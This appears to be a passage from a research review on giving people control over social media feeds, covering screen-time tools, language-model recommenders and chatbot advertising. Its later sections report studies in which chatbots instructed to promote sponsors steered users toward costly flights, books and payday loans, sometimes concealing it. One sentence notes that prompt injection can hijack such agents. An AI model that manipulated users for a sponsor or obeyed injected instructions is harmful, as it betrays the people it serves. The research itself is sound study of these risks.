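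The complaint also alleges that TikTok didn't want the feature to have a large effect. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. An executive allegedly approved it only on condition that it had little effect on the company's core metrics. The first measure of success was public trust gained through media coverage, and time saved was not among the measures. TikTok replied that the complaint contains misleading quotations and takes outdated documents out of context.

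If the figures are right, the prompt failed at its stated purpose. But it was a weak reminder from a company that earns more when people ignore it, so we can't conclude much from its failure about reminders in general. Who chooses the limit also matters. Adults who set their own limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment cut their use by 16%.

Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) tested reminders that people set for themselves in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, a small trial of an app called Wellspent. They randomly gave the app to half of 70 iPhone users, most of them students or young professionals. Those given the app chose which other apps to restrict and how soon a reminder should fill the screen. They could always dismiss the reminder and carry on.

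By the third week, the Wellspent group's daily time on their most problematic app had fallen from 77 minutes to 46, while the other group's had risen from 59 to 63. The researchers estimate that Wellspent reduced use by 29 minutes a day. However, only 45 people supplied screen-time figures, and the Wellspent group started higher, so part of its fall may have been a return to normal. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes Wellspent.

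People left the app within a minute after about a third of the reminders. The totals for the second week work out at roughly 80 reminders per person per day. Participants complained about a bug that made dismissed reminders reappear, which may account for some of these.

Although the Wellspent group's use dropped, their confidence that they could regulate it rose only about as much as the other group's, perhaps because the weekly surveys made everyone think about their habits. The trial also found no clear effect on its main outcome, a set of questions about problematic social media use, such as whether it had harmed people's work or studies.

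Designers can also make an app slightly awkward to use instead of interrupting the user. *InteractOut* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this by interfering with ordinary touch gestures. In a five-week experiment with 42 people, this cut use by 15.6% more than a timed lockout did, and people accepted it more readily.

None of these results shows whether people lost time they would rather have kept. Results from MyTime, an app that Alexis Hiniker and colleagues described in 2016, come closer because people first said which apps were a poor use of their time. The app then showed them how long they had spent and reminded them of their goals for the day. El Malki and colleagues report that use of the "poor" apps fell by 21%, while use of the apps people considered useful didn't change. That is a better result than an equal cut across the whole phone. But people often find the same app both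 useful and wasteful, and a tool that tracks only whole apps can't separate a bicycle repair video from the ten clips that follow it.

### What makes people feel in control on YouTube

In a 2021 study, Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 American YouTube users which three things about the mobile app made them feel most in control of their time and which three made them feel least in control. The table shows how often people mentioned some of the main features.

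| Feature | Mentions | Share of mentions that described less control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People felt more in control when they chose something in advance, such as a playlist, and less when the app acted before they asked it to. More relevant recommendations wouldn't necessarily help. All 42 comments about irrelevant recommendations described a loss of control, but so did 53% of the 45 comments about relevant ones, because people found it hard to refuse a video that suited them. Lukoff and colleagues conclude that a recommender should first determine whether to recommend anything, for example at two in the morning.

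People don't always want more control. In design sessions with 13 other users, participants wanted it when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, but preferred to let YouTube choose what to show them when they wanted to relax. The nurse who watches cookery videos after work might find a search box on an empty screen to be another chore.

These answers record how people feel, which can be misleading. People credited their own willpower for feeling in control in 28 survey responses but blamed it for feeling out of control in only one, so they may be too quick to blame the app. They can also feel in control when they aren't, as with a slider that has no effect.

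An experiment with a redesigned version of Twitter supports the idea that changes inside an app matter more to people's sense of agency than tools that monitor or interrupt their use. In *Monitoring Screen Time or Redesigning It*, Zhang, Lukoff and colleagues (2022) found that filters for tweets and a notice that there was nothing new left to read increased this sense of agency. A usage dashboard and prompts to close the app did not, and participants said such tools were for "other people".

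*Nudging Users or Redesigning Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) compared nudges with redesigned interfaces. Participants preferred the nudges because they supported conscious use without changing the rest of the experience.

### More time, better spent

Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2023) built and tested SwitchTube, an Android app for watching YouTube videos. They first surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to take more control of their time on YouTube or planned to within a month. Of the goals that people named, 37% were about spending less time there and 51% were about watching different things, such as more educational videos. Ordinary screen-time tools don't help people change what they watch.

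The researchers then recruited 46 of the people who wanted to change and gave them three versions of the app for a week each. Explore had endless recommendations and autoplay, and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless people turned them on, and had no autoplay or related videos. Switch let people move between the two at any time. After using the app, people rated the session from 1 to 7.

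| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Supported personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People spent 24% longer in the Focus version than in the Explore version, but they felt more in control in Focus and thought the time served their goals better. They also started fewer videos in Focus and spent longer on each. A regulator who aimed only to reduce screen time would choose Explore, even though people rated it worse.

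The comparison favours Focus somewhat, because the researchers had designed Explore to be distracting. But Explore's recommendations weren't personalised, so it may have been less tempting than YouTube itself. The researchers also didn't measure how long participants spent on YouTube during the study. Perhaps Focus replaced some of that time and Explore didn't, because it was too poor a substitute. If so, the extra 28 minutes didn't add to participants' total viewing time.

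Switch got the highest ratings, but everyone used it last, and its lead over Focus in ratings of control and goals could be due to chance. How people used it is more informative. They switched a median of 8.5 times in the week, often starting in Focus to find a particular video and then turning on Explore to see related ones. They could have turned on Explore at any moment, but Lukoff and colleagues think this small commitment worked because it helped people avoid the tempting homepage, which is easier than resisting it.

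### Whether the benefits last

Critics point out that these tools' effects often fade. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, an experiment with features built into iPhones, participants began returning to their old pattern of use after a few days. People also tend to make the tools less demanding. Users of HabitLab, a research tool for reducing time online, typically started with harder interventions and moved to easier ones, though they still hoped to go back one day.

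The long-run evidence for one sec is more encouraging. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed the records of 1,039 people who had used the app for an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, they tried to open the restricted apps less often, but when they did try, they became more likely to continue past the delay (six seconds by default). The researchers took this as a sign that the remaining visits were more intentional, though people may also have become used to the delay.

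Many users took breaks from one sec. Their use of the restricted apps appeared to rise during a break and fall quickly when they resumed. Relying on one sec as people rely on reading glasses is reasonable if the aim is to spend less time on those apps, but harder to defend if the aim is for people to manage without help. Grüning's dissertation, *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, argues for designs that teach people about digital environments and their own habits so that they can intervene effectively themselves.

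### Who keeps using the tools

Studies of an app's existing users miss everyone who has already deleted it, and the people with the least self-control may be the first to delete it. They also miss people who never install it. Of the 120 people whom Mertens and colleagues screened for the Wellspent trial, 33 didn't install the app.

The 18 people who dropped out of the trial had felt more positive about their social media use at the start than those who stayed, so there is little sign that the people who most needed help were the ones who left. An earlier analysis of the same trial found no overall effect on stress, but stress fell among Wellspent users whose phone use was more problematic at the start. These groups are small, so the results are only suggestive.

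In *Gradual Interventions*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues tested ways of interrupting infinite scrolling. Highly impulsive people found a plain pop-up more effective than subtler, gradual interventions, while the type of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity. A gentle default could therefore suit most people but fail those who have the most trouble stopping.

### Whose job it is

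Another objection is that these tools leave individuals to fix a problem that a company profits from. Nina has to find a tool, choose sensible settings and keep it switched on, while the platform can change its app at any time. If she fails, she is likely to blame herself.

*Citizens Versus the Internet* still makes the case for putting people in charge. Changing their own defaults and installing blockers takes time and perhaps guidance, but it lets people decide which goals matter to them. Other people can help. In *Empowering students to achieve their device use goals*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2024) helped students state what they wanted from their devices and choose tools to match, and the students reported a large increase in self-control. The increase was only self-reported, but the support was aimed at the step where a tired person choosing settings alone might give up.

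Individuals and outside developers are limited in what they can change without the platform's cooperation. While building SwitchTube, Lukoff and colleagues found that YouTube had cut the standard daily allowance for requests to its data service from a million units to 10,000. Each search used 100 units, so the whole app could make at most 100 searches a day. They applied for a larger allowance but got no reply, and contacts in managerial jobs at Google couldn't help. They eventually paid for a different Google service to supply the search results.

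## Can language models give users control of their feeds?

Outside developers might need less help from a platform if software could browse it as a person does. Lazar and colleagues want this done by user-side agents, which are language-model agents that select content for a user and are accountable to that user, not to a platform. Such an agent could combine material from blogs, newsletters and several social networks into one feed, even where a platform limits automated requests, as YouTube did. Nina could ask for news of Sam and one good history video each evening without opening the apps they came from.

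Such an agent wouldn't need a large platform's records of users' behaviour, because a language model can process each post itself and compare it with a written description of what the user wants. If that works well, a small company or a research lab could run a good recommender.

Lazar and colleagues compare setting up such a recommender to training a human assistant, who can act on an instruction straight away. Nina could ask why a post appeared and then edit the sentence in her profile that led to it. The researchers concede that a model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer, so she might edit the wrong sentence.

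They name four hurdles:

- **Finding candidates.** The agent needs a pool to choose from, and a single index of everything online could give its owner much of the power that platforms have now. Lazar and colleagues suggest that small models could draw up a rough shortlist for stronger models to rank.
- **Computing cost.** Language models need far more computing than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades.
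- **Representing preferences.** Models had not yet shown that they could keep a stable picture of one person's values over a long period.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone can hide instructions in a post or web page, and an agent that processes the page may follow them.

Lazar and colleagues think that researchers can overcome all four, but that only building and testing complete systems would show whether they can. They also expect some users to find the extra effort too much, and admit there is "no easy solution" to this.

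Schuster and Lazar hope that an agent could give people reasons to consider, as well as a better feed. It might explain, for example, that it usually leaves out posts about the culture war because they make the user angry, but is showing this one because it concerns an important referendum. The user can accept or reject that reason, whereas a score of 1.50 doesn't include a reason to evaluate. Such explanations would be scaffolding, meaning support that helps people exercise a skill instead of exercising it for them. This would work only if people kept reading the explanations, and Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that people may not be willing to spend time training an agent.

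### How a request becomes part of the score

A language model can also do a smaller job inside an ordinary recommender. CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues developed, adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

Here $r$ is a request in the user's own words, and $v$ estimates how satisfied user $u$ would be with item $i$ given that request. The weight $w_{\text{control}}$ sets how much the request counts relative to the other terms in the formula.

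Suppose the user who was choosing between the clip, the friend's post and the history video types "more history, and fewer strangers picking fights". The base scores below are from the original example, and the values of $v$ are invented.

| Item | Base score | Match with the request ($v$) | Score if $w_{\text{control}}$ is 1 | Score if $w_{\text{control}}$ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative clip | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
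| Friend's post | 1.40 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| History video | 0.23 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 2.03 |

With a weight of 1, the request moves the friend's post above the clip, but the history video stays last even though the user asked for history. The video reaches the top only when the weight exceeds about 1.67. At either weight, the platform could truthfully say that it takes requests into account. Carroll and colleagues expect companies to choose the weight through A/B tests, though they note that a platform could let users set it themselves. If the tests measure only engagement, the company will tend to choose a weight at which requests reduce engagement only slightly.

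A sum works better for requests to see more of something than for requests never to see it. The clip doesn't match the request at all, but it keeps its 1.50 and would still rank above items with low scores. Carroll and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative. Multiplying each base score by $v$ gives the clip 0, the friend's post 0.28 and the history video 0.21. The clip now ranks last, but the video is second again because its base score reflects so little of its appeal.

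### Why one computation is enough

The obvious way to find $v$ is to ask a language model how well each item suits the request. With ten million items, that takes ten million queries every time somebody types a sentence. CTRL-Rec avoids this by distillation, in which researchers train a cheaper system to reproduce a costly model's answers. Carroll and colleagues did this for films:

1. They had one language model write a summary of each film and another invent requests, based on the ratings of real users of MovieLens, the film site. The requests ranged from passing moods to standing rules and wishes to develop a new taste.
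2. A large model rated how well randomly chosen films suited each request, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged over the probabilities that the model gave to each number, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 counted as 4.4. They collected 220,000 examples.
3. They trained two models that turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. One model, $f$, handles the request and the other, $g$, handles the film. Training adjusts both until multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results roughly reproduces the large model's rating, so that $v(u,i,r) \approx f(u,r)^{T} g(i)$.
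4. They computed the films' embeddings in advance and stored them.

When a user types a request, the system computes only one new embedding, for the request itself. The rest is multiplication and addition, which computers do quickly. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for ten million items and 1,000 people making requests at once, this is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying the large model about every item.

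The speed also lets a request influence retrieval and bring in history videos that would otherwise never have reached the ranking stage. Embeddings can put some items first that sliders can't, such as the funny history video that didn't come first at any setting of Nina's two sliders. An embedding typically has hundreds of numbers or more, so a request for funny history can favour videos that are both funny and about history over plain lectures and plain comedy.

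The distilled system also repeats the large model's mistakes. If that model rates solemn films as "thoughtful" and overlooks thoughtful comedies, so will the copy. Because the system scores items one at a time, it can't handle a request about the whole feed, such as half of one thing and half of another. This is a serious limitation because people's reflective preferences are often about the mix. Someone who wants news of friends and a few silly clips on work nights would object to seeing twenty clips, even if each one was fine on its own.

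### Steering film recommendations

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far typed requests could move a set of recommendations. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. A simulated user could filter by genre and decade, or combine those filters with up to three rounds of requests. Adding requests closed 30% to about 45% of the distance that remained after the best filters.

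The simulated user was a language model that could compare its results with the target list after every attempt. Real people have no such list, and may not know what they want until they see it. The experiment therefore shows how far users can steer the system with words when they know exactly what they want.

The researchers then recruited 19 people who use Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and typed requests, in varying order. They rated each version from 1 to 7.

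| Average result | Filters and requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Able to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort needed (difference could be chance) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" (difference could be chance) | 16% | 14% |

Because every participant tried both versions, a group of 19 was enough to detect a large difference, and the three-point gap in how well people could express themselves is large. The study is much weaker evidence for Carroll and colleagues' claim that requests don't reduce engagement. The difference in engagement could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove there was no real difference, and clicks on "Interested" over eight minutes are little evidence of how long people would use a service.

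In this study, the researchers gave the request a weight of 0.995 and combined the films' rankings on each measure instead of their raw scores. If the other 0.005 went to the engagement ranking, then in a pool of 87,000 films, moving from the bottom of that ranking to the top was worth as much as climbing about 440 places in the ranking by request. In that case, the request narrowed the pool to a few hundred films, and the person's viewing history still helped to choose among them.

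Participants used requests in ways that filters don't allow. One asked for films to watch with his partner. Another began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she didn't want exactly what she had described. Film enthusiasts may be unusually good at making such requests. Choosing a film is also easier than controlling a feed, because no clip is already playing while people think about what they want.

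### Building a feed from a description

Bonsai, which El Malki and colleagues built for the social network Bluesky, ranks posts without using predicted engagement. The user describes a feed in ordinary language. A language model suggests accounts, lists and searches to draw posts from, and turns the description into separate instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit both the sources and the instructions. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the instructions. Bonsai removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, weighted as the user chooses.

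Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in the summer of 2025, for a median of 11 days, and built 36 feeds. Many wanted to remove posts as well as find them. One participant followed researchers who also posted about politics, and Bonsai let him keep the research without the politics, which muting 30 keywords had failed to do. Seven annotators checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions and judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

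Some participants liked being able to react to posts in Bonsai without worrying that they would get more of the same. They could do this because Bonsai doesn't use people's behaviour, such as likes and replies, to rank posts. A chronological feed has the same benefit, but it only orders posts by time.

The extra control took more work than participants were used to. Four of the fifteen put considerable effort into refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made a few edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or started another. Those who persisted tended to have built custom feeds before or to want something very specific, such as posts about particular college basketball teams. One satisfied participant still wanted "to continue to be lazy" on social media and hoped for a mixture of instructions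 and learning from behaviour.

Other difficulties came from having to put preferences into words. One participant disliked posts that promoted a tool without quite advertising it, but couldn't define this kind of post. Another wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through it. With a feed that learns from behaviour, this person would not have had to make that decision. That could be seen as a kindness or a loss of control, depending on whether one thinks people should have to acknowledge what they choose to ignore.

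All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group. It can't show what share of ordinary users would keep using such a tool. It is more useful for identifying problems, because if several keen, highly educated volunteers have trouble describing what they want, people who care less probably will too.

### An interview before the feed

People who can't describe the feed they want might get a better one by answering questions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 Americans. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics, and preferred tone or style. The other half wrote a second description, with written advice to consider the same things. A language model used each description to select from up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants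 compared the feeds from their first and second attempts.

The questions often revealed obvious details that people had left out. One participant had asked for news of "my community" without naming a place, so the interviewer asked where it was. Another had asked for sports and got mostly soccer, when he wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

| Participants' choice | After the interview | After the written advice |
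|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

More people liked the new feed after the interview than after the written advice, and about as many disliked it. The interview seems mostly to have made the new feed more distinct, whereas people who followed the written advice often could hardly tell their two feeds apart.

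Some who preferred their first feed complained that the new one was repetitive. Others' feeds had so many conditions that few good posts met them. One participant asked for Star Wars posts both times and got fewer after the interview, because posts that met the other conditions crowded them out. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for kinds of posts that were scarce.

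Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview-built feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds built from their first descriptions, and disliked 22% instead of 28%. This is a modest improvement, roughly one more liked post and one fewer disliked post in a feed of twenty. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Those who had been through it gave lower ratings even to the feed they had described beforehand, perhaps because they now had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

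That could be a sign of reflection, but the interviewer may also have supplied some of the preferences. Participants frequently repeated its examples or pasted them into their answers. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly construct their preferences during the interview, and recommend that systems present suggestions as provisional. Suppose the interviewer asks Nina whether she prefers "light humour" or "a neutral tone", and she picks humour, though she had never thought about it before. She may have discovered a preference or just picked an option to be polite.

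With 400 people and random assignment, this study is much better than the smaller ones for estimating an average effect. But participants rated their feeds within minutes of creating them, not after a week of use, and those who had worked hard on the second version may have recognised it and wanted it to be better.

### Prompts during use

Even a good description goes out of date, and people forget that they can change it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to address both problems with a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. The extension asks people for feedback while they scroll. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to create a preference for avoiding them. If it can't tell whether a video fits an existing preference, it asks the user. It also summarises what the person has been watching and how their preferences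 have changed the feed.

Compass also acts without being asked. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wanted more of, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that isn't enough, it inserts videos into the feed directly. It also removes videos on unwanted topics before the user reaches them. YouTube then logs views and likes that no person made, so its recommender receives the user's reflective preferences as if they were behaviour.

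Fifteen people took part over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a simpler version in which they wrote preferences on a separate page and pressed a button whenever they wanted the extension to steer the feed again.

| Average result | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what people wanted more of | 49% | 20% |
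| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 59% | 21% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Ease-of-use score, out of 100 (difference could be chance) | 84 | 83 |

The seven people with the simpler version made only one refinement between them, and one person forgot the extension was there. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. The other figures are less precise. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive, and found no clear difference in how purposefully people said they scrolled, whether they felt they had spent their time well, or how many unwanted videos they saw.

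Most of the improvement in the feeds probably came from the automatic steering rather than from reflection. Compass ran 21.5 rounds of simulated viewing per person, compared with 5.9 for the simpler version. The Compass feeds also matched people's wishes well from the first session, before anyone had had much time to reflect. The other group's feeds started far behind but improved by about 6 percentage points more per session than the Compass feeds. At that rate, they would have caught up by about the eighth session, though the estimate is rough and the study ended after five. Testing a version that steered the feed automatically but never asked questions would separate the effect of steering from that of reflection.

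Participants' preferences were nearly always about topics, such as Beatles history or restaurants in New York. They seldom mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use, even though the extension showed them summaries of their viewing. Barua and colleagues suspect that a prompt beside a video leads people to think about that video. Such a prompt might lead Nina to ask for better clips when she actually objects to watching clips at all. The sessions had a fixed length, so the study couldn't test whether anyone stopped when they meant to.

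### Whether it costs too much

El Malki and colleagues didn't expect a large platform to adopt Bonsai's design, because running a large language model on every post for every user would be too slow and expensive. Popowski and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2026. Their system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed.

These objections apply to systems that ask a language model about every combination of person and post. If a million people each have 1,000 new candidate posts a day, drawn from a shared pool of five million, such a system makes a billion queries a day. A system that uses embeddings processes each of the five million posts once for everybody, and processes a person's request only when it changes.

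The cheaper method may not be much less accurate. Barua and colleagues asked participants whether videos fitted their preferences and compared the answers with those of two automatic methods. They used a standard measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches, where 1 is perfect. Compass's embeddings scored 0.73 when each preference came with two example videos, and a language model that assessed each pair of video and preference separately scored 0.74. A simpler way of using the embeddings scored 0.79. The test had only 408 pairs, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

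Meta's test of Shape Your Feed used a language model to score posts in a working feed, which is stronger evidence that cost no longer rules these systems out. The test is also the largest trial of the idea described here. Its effects were small, perhaps because many people never used the control, whereas the small studies asked every participant to use the tool.

Cost may still determine who can offer such a system. Embeddings save money only if someone has already processed the whole pool of posts. A platform that owns the pool can do this easily, but an independent agent would find it hard because it has to gather posts from elsewhere. The cheapest design so far therefore suits large platforms best, although Lazar and colleagues want recommenders that don't depend on them.

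### How often to ask

A designer who wants a feed to follow people's reflective preferences can ask for instructions once, keep asking, or let an agent work out what people want and act on it. Asking once takes people the least time, but their wishes change and their first descriptions leave things out. The simpler version of Compass worked much like this, and its users hardly ever revised what they had written. A one-time instruction best suits wishes that stay the same, such as never seeing betting tips.

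Frequent prompts keep the instructions up to date and give people a moment to think while scrolling. That moment matters in itself on Kärki's account of autonomy, because asking Nina whether she wants more videos like this one could give her a chance to act on her desire to answer Sam. But prompts can also become an interruption. Compass users found them unobtrusive over five sessions and became somewhat less likely to reject them over time. A few hours of use can't show whether users would still read the prompts after six months or dismiss them unread.

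An agent that decides alone spares people the effort of choosing, which may be what they want when they open an app to relax. It could also detect things Nina would never think to mention, such as Sam not having posted for three weeks. But if it chose the right posts for her each evening, she would be like the child whose parents choose good programmes. She would also have to trust the agent, and one that acts without her approval leaves more room for her to become dependent on it and for it to serve other interests besides hers.

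The studies offer some support for dividing the work between people and software. People are poor at maintaining a feed, such as by checking whether it has drifted and pressing a button to correct it, and software can do that for them. They are better at reacting to a specific question or example than at writing a complete description of what they want. A recommender could therefore follow settled preferences by itself and ask only when it is unsure or when its next step would noticeably change what the person sees. If Nina asks for fewer clips and then watches six in a row, it should ask whether she has changed her mind instead of deciding for her.

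None of the four studies tested whether such help builds a skill. Researchers could test this by giving people a language-model recommender for three months, then returning them to an ordinary feed and comparing them with people who had used the ordinary feed throughout. If the recommender had helped its users build a skill, they should be better than the comparison group at noticing when they have stopped doing what they meant to do, but they should be no better if it had only chosen well on their behalf.

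## How language-model recommenders could weaken control

A language model can follow an advertiser's instructions as readily as Nina's, and she may not be able to tell from its answers which it is following. Such a recommender could leave people with less control than they have now. It may favour whoever pays for it, or use information about people to influence them. Sellers may learn to manipulate its recommendations. And people who let it choose for them may get worse at choosing for themselves.

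### Whom the agent works for

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that runs or hopes to run a platform, and it furthers that company's interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and might run on the user's own device. It is a user-side agent that can also shop, make bookings and send messages. Most real agents will probably fall between the two.

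Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default, because platforms already have the users and the data, and have spent billions on models and need to recoup the money. People who use several apps today see selections from several companies. If a single agent browsed everything for Nina, the company that owned it could influence everything she sees and how the agent describes it. The agent might mention a lecture flatly, introduce a sponsor's series warmly, and express mild approval when she picks the series.

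One objection to agent advocates is that people may prefer platform agents because they are more convenient and secure. Another is that a company selling advocates wants to make money, and may stop acting in users' interests once it has enough customers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these are real obstacles, but think even moving part of the way towards advocates would help. That seems right, but given these obstacles, users can't trust an agent just because it is sold as an advocate. They also need some way to find out who pays for it.

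### A bookshop with a persuasive assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant can push people towards sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. In the last column of the table, people who noticed no favouritism score zero.

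| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, but when the researchers told the models to persuade people, about 34 more in every 100 chose a sponsored book. The models praised the sponsored books and undersold the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Underselling predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did.

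The labels and the warning helped people notice the promotion, but the estimated reduction in sponsored choices was only 5.7 percentage points, and the true reduction could be about 12 points or zero.

It is less clear that the persuasion left people worse off. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly a third of people kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had kept their book therefore passed Sahebi and Formosa's test, since they still endorsed the choice after learning how they had come to make it. But their alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have picked without the persuasion.

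*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested travel assistants, repeating and extending a study led by Addison Wu. Each model's instructions identified certain airlines as sponsors of the booking site. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%.

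This defence takes little effort, but it works only for people who suspect they need it, and someone in financial distress may not think to ask for a table. In another of the tests, a user described being in such distress, and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. The ten models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 replies.

### How assistants place advertisements now

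These experiments show what models do when a company tells them to favour sponsors. OpenAI says it does not do this in ChatGPT, where it began testing ads in February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free and cheapest plans see labelled ads that are separate from the answer and don't influence it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that also found the ads separate from the answer and below it. This is more like the bookshop that only placed sponsored books first than the one with a persuasive assistant.

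Other companies bring ads and answers closer together. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below its response, but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation. Google can place ads above or below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A business could use such an agent to persuade people, although they would first have clicked on something labelled as an ad.

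In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that people seldom dismissed the ads. These findings are less reassuring because people often don't notice when something has influenced them. In the bookshop study, only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page.

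### Suggestions and longer conversations

A chatbot that follows each answer with a suggested question can prolong a conversation, much as autoplay prolongs a feed. Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions, according to *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025). Most popular search engines, by contrast, have policies against letting advertising revenue affect the searches they suggest.

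Whether a company wants longer conversations depends partly on how it earns money. The company pays for the computing behind every reply, so a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee becomes less profitable the longer they chat. Advertising can reverse this. People on OpenAI's free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer free messages a day, which suggests that the company sees ads as paying for the extra messages. By the end of August 2026, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that this income helps keep ChatGPT free for people who can't or won't pay.

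OpenAI's biggest competitors have made the lack of ads a selling point, running Super Bowl commercials that presented advertising as a threat to the integrity of chatbots (Snyder, *Advertising in AI Chatbots*). But a company without ads may still profit from customers who feel unable to leave. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) imagines a companion chatbot that someone has talked to since their teens, and compares it to a beloved pet that a private company holds hostage. Lazar adds that a new owner could change the chatbot's personality or politics by rewriting its instructions. Lazar also cites 2023 research on optimising chatbots for engagement.

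These incentives don't prove that assistants keep people talking for longer than they would choose. A company could test this in the way suggested earlier for ranked feeds, by removing follow-up suggestions for a random group and offering everyone the same tool for limiting their use.

### Knowledge that serves both sides

Even an assistant whose priorities never changed could serve its user less well as it learned more about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a better model of a person helps a platform find what that person wants, but also helps advertisers reach them. The net effect depends on how closely the user's interests match the advertisers', and on whose interests the new information predicts better.

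Suppose an assistant shows Nina one item each evening and gives equal weight to her interests and an advertiser's. It can show a history video, worth 4 to her and nothing to the advertiser (all values here are invented), or a casino ad, worth nothing to her. The ad is worth 10 to the advertiser on the one evening in five when she feels low and is likely to respond, and 2 on the others. If the assistant can't tell these evenings apart, the ad is worth 3.6 on average, less than the video's 4, so it always shows the video. Once it can recognise her low evenings, it shows her the ad on those, and her average gain falls from 4 to 3.2.

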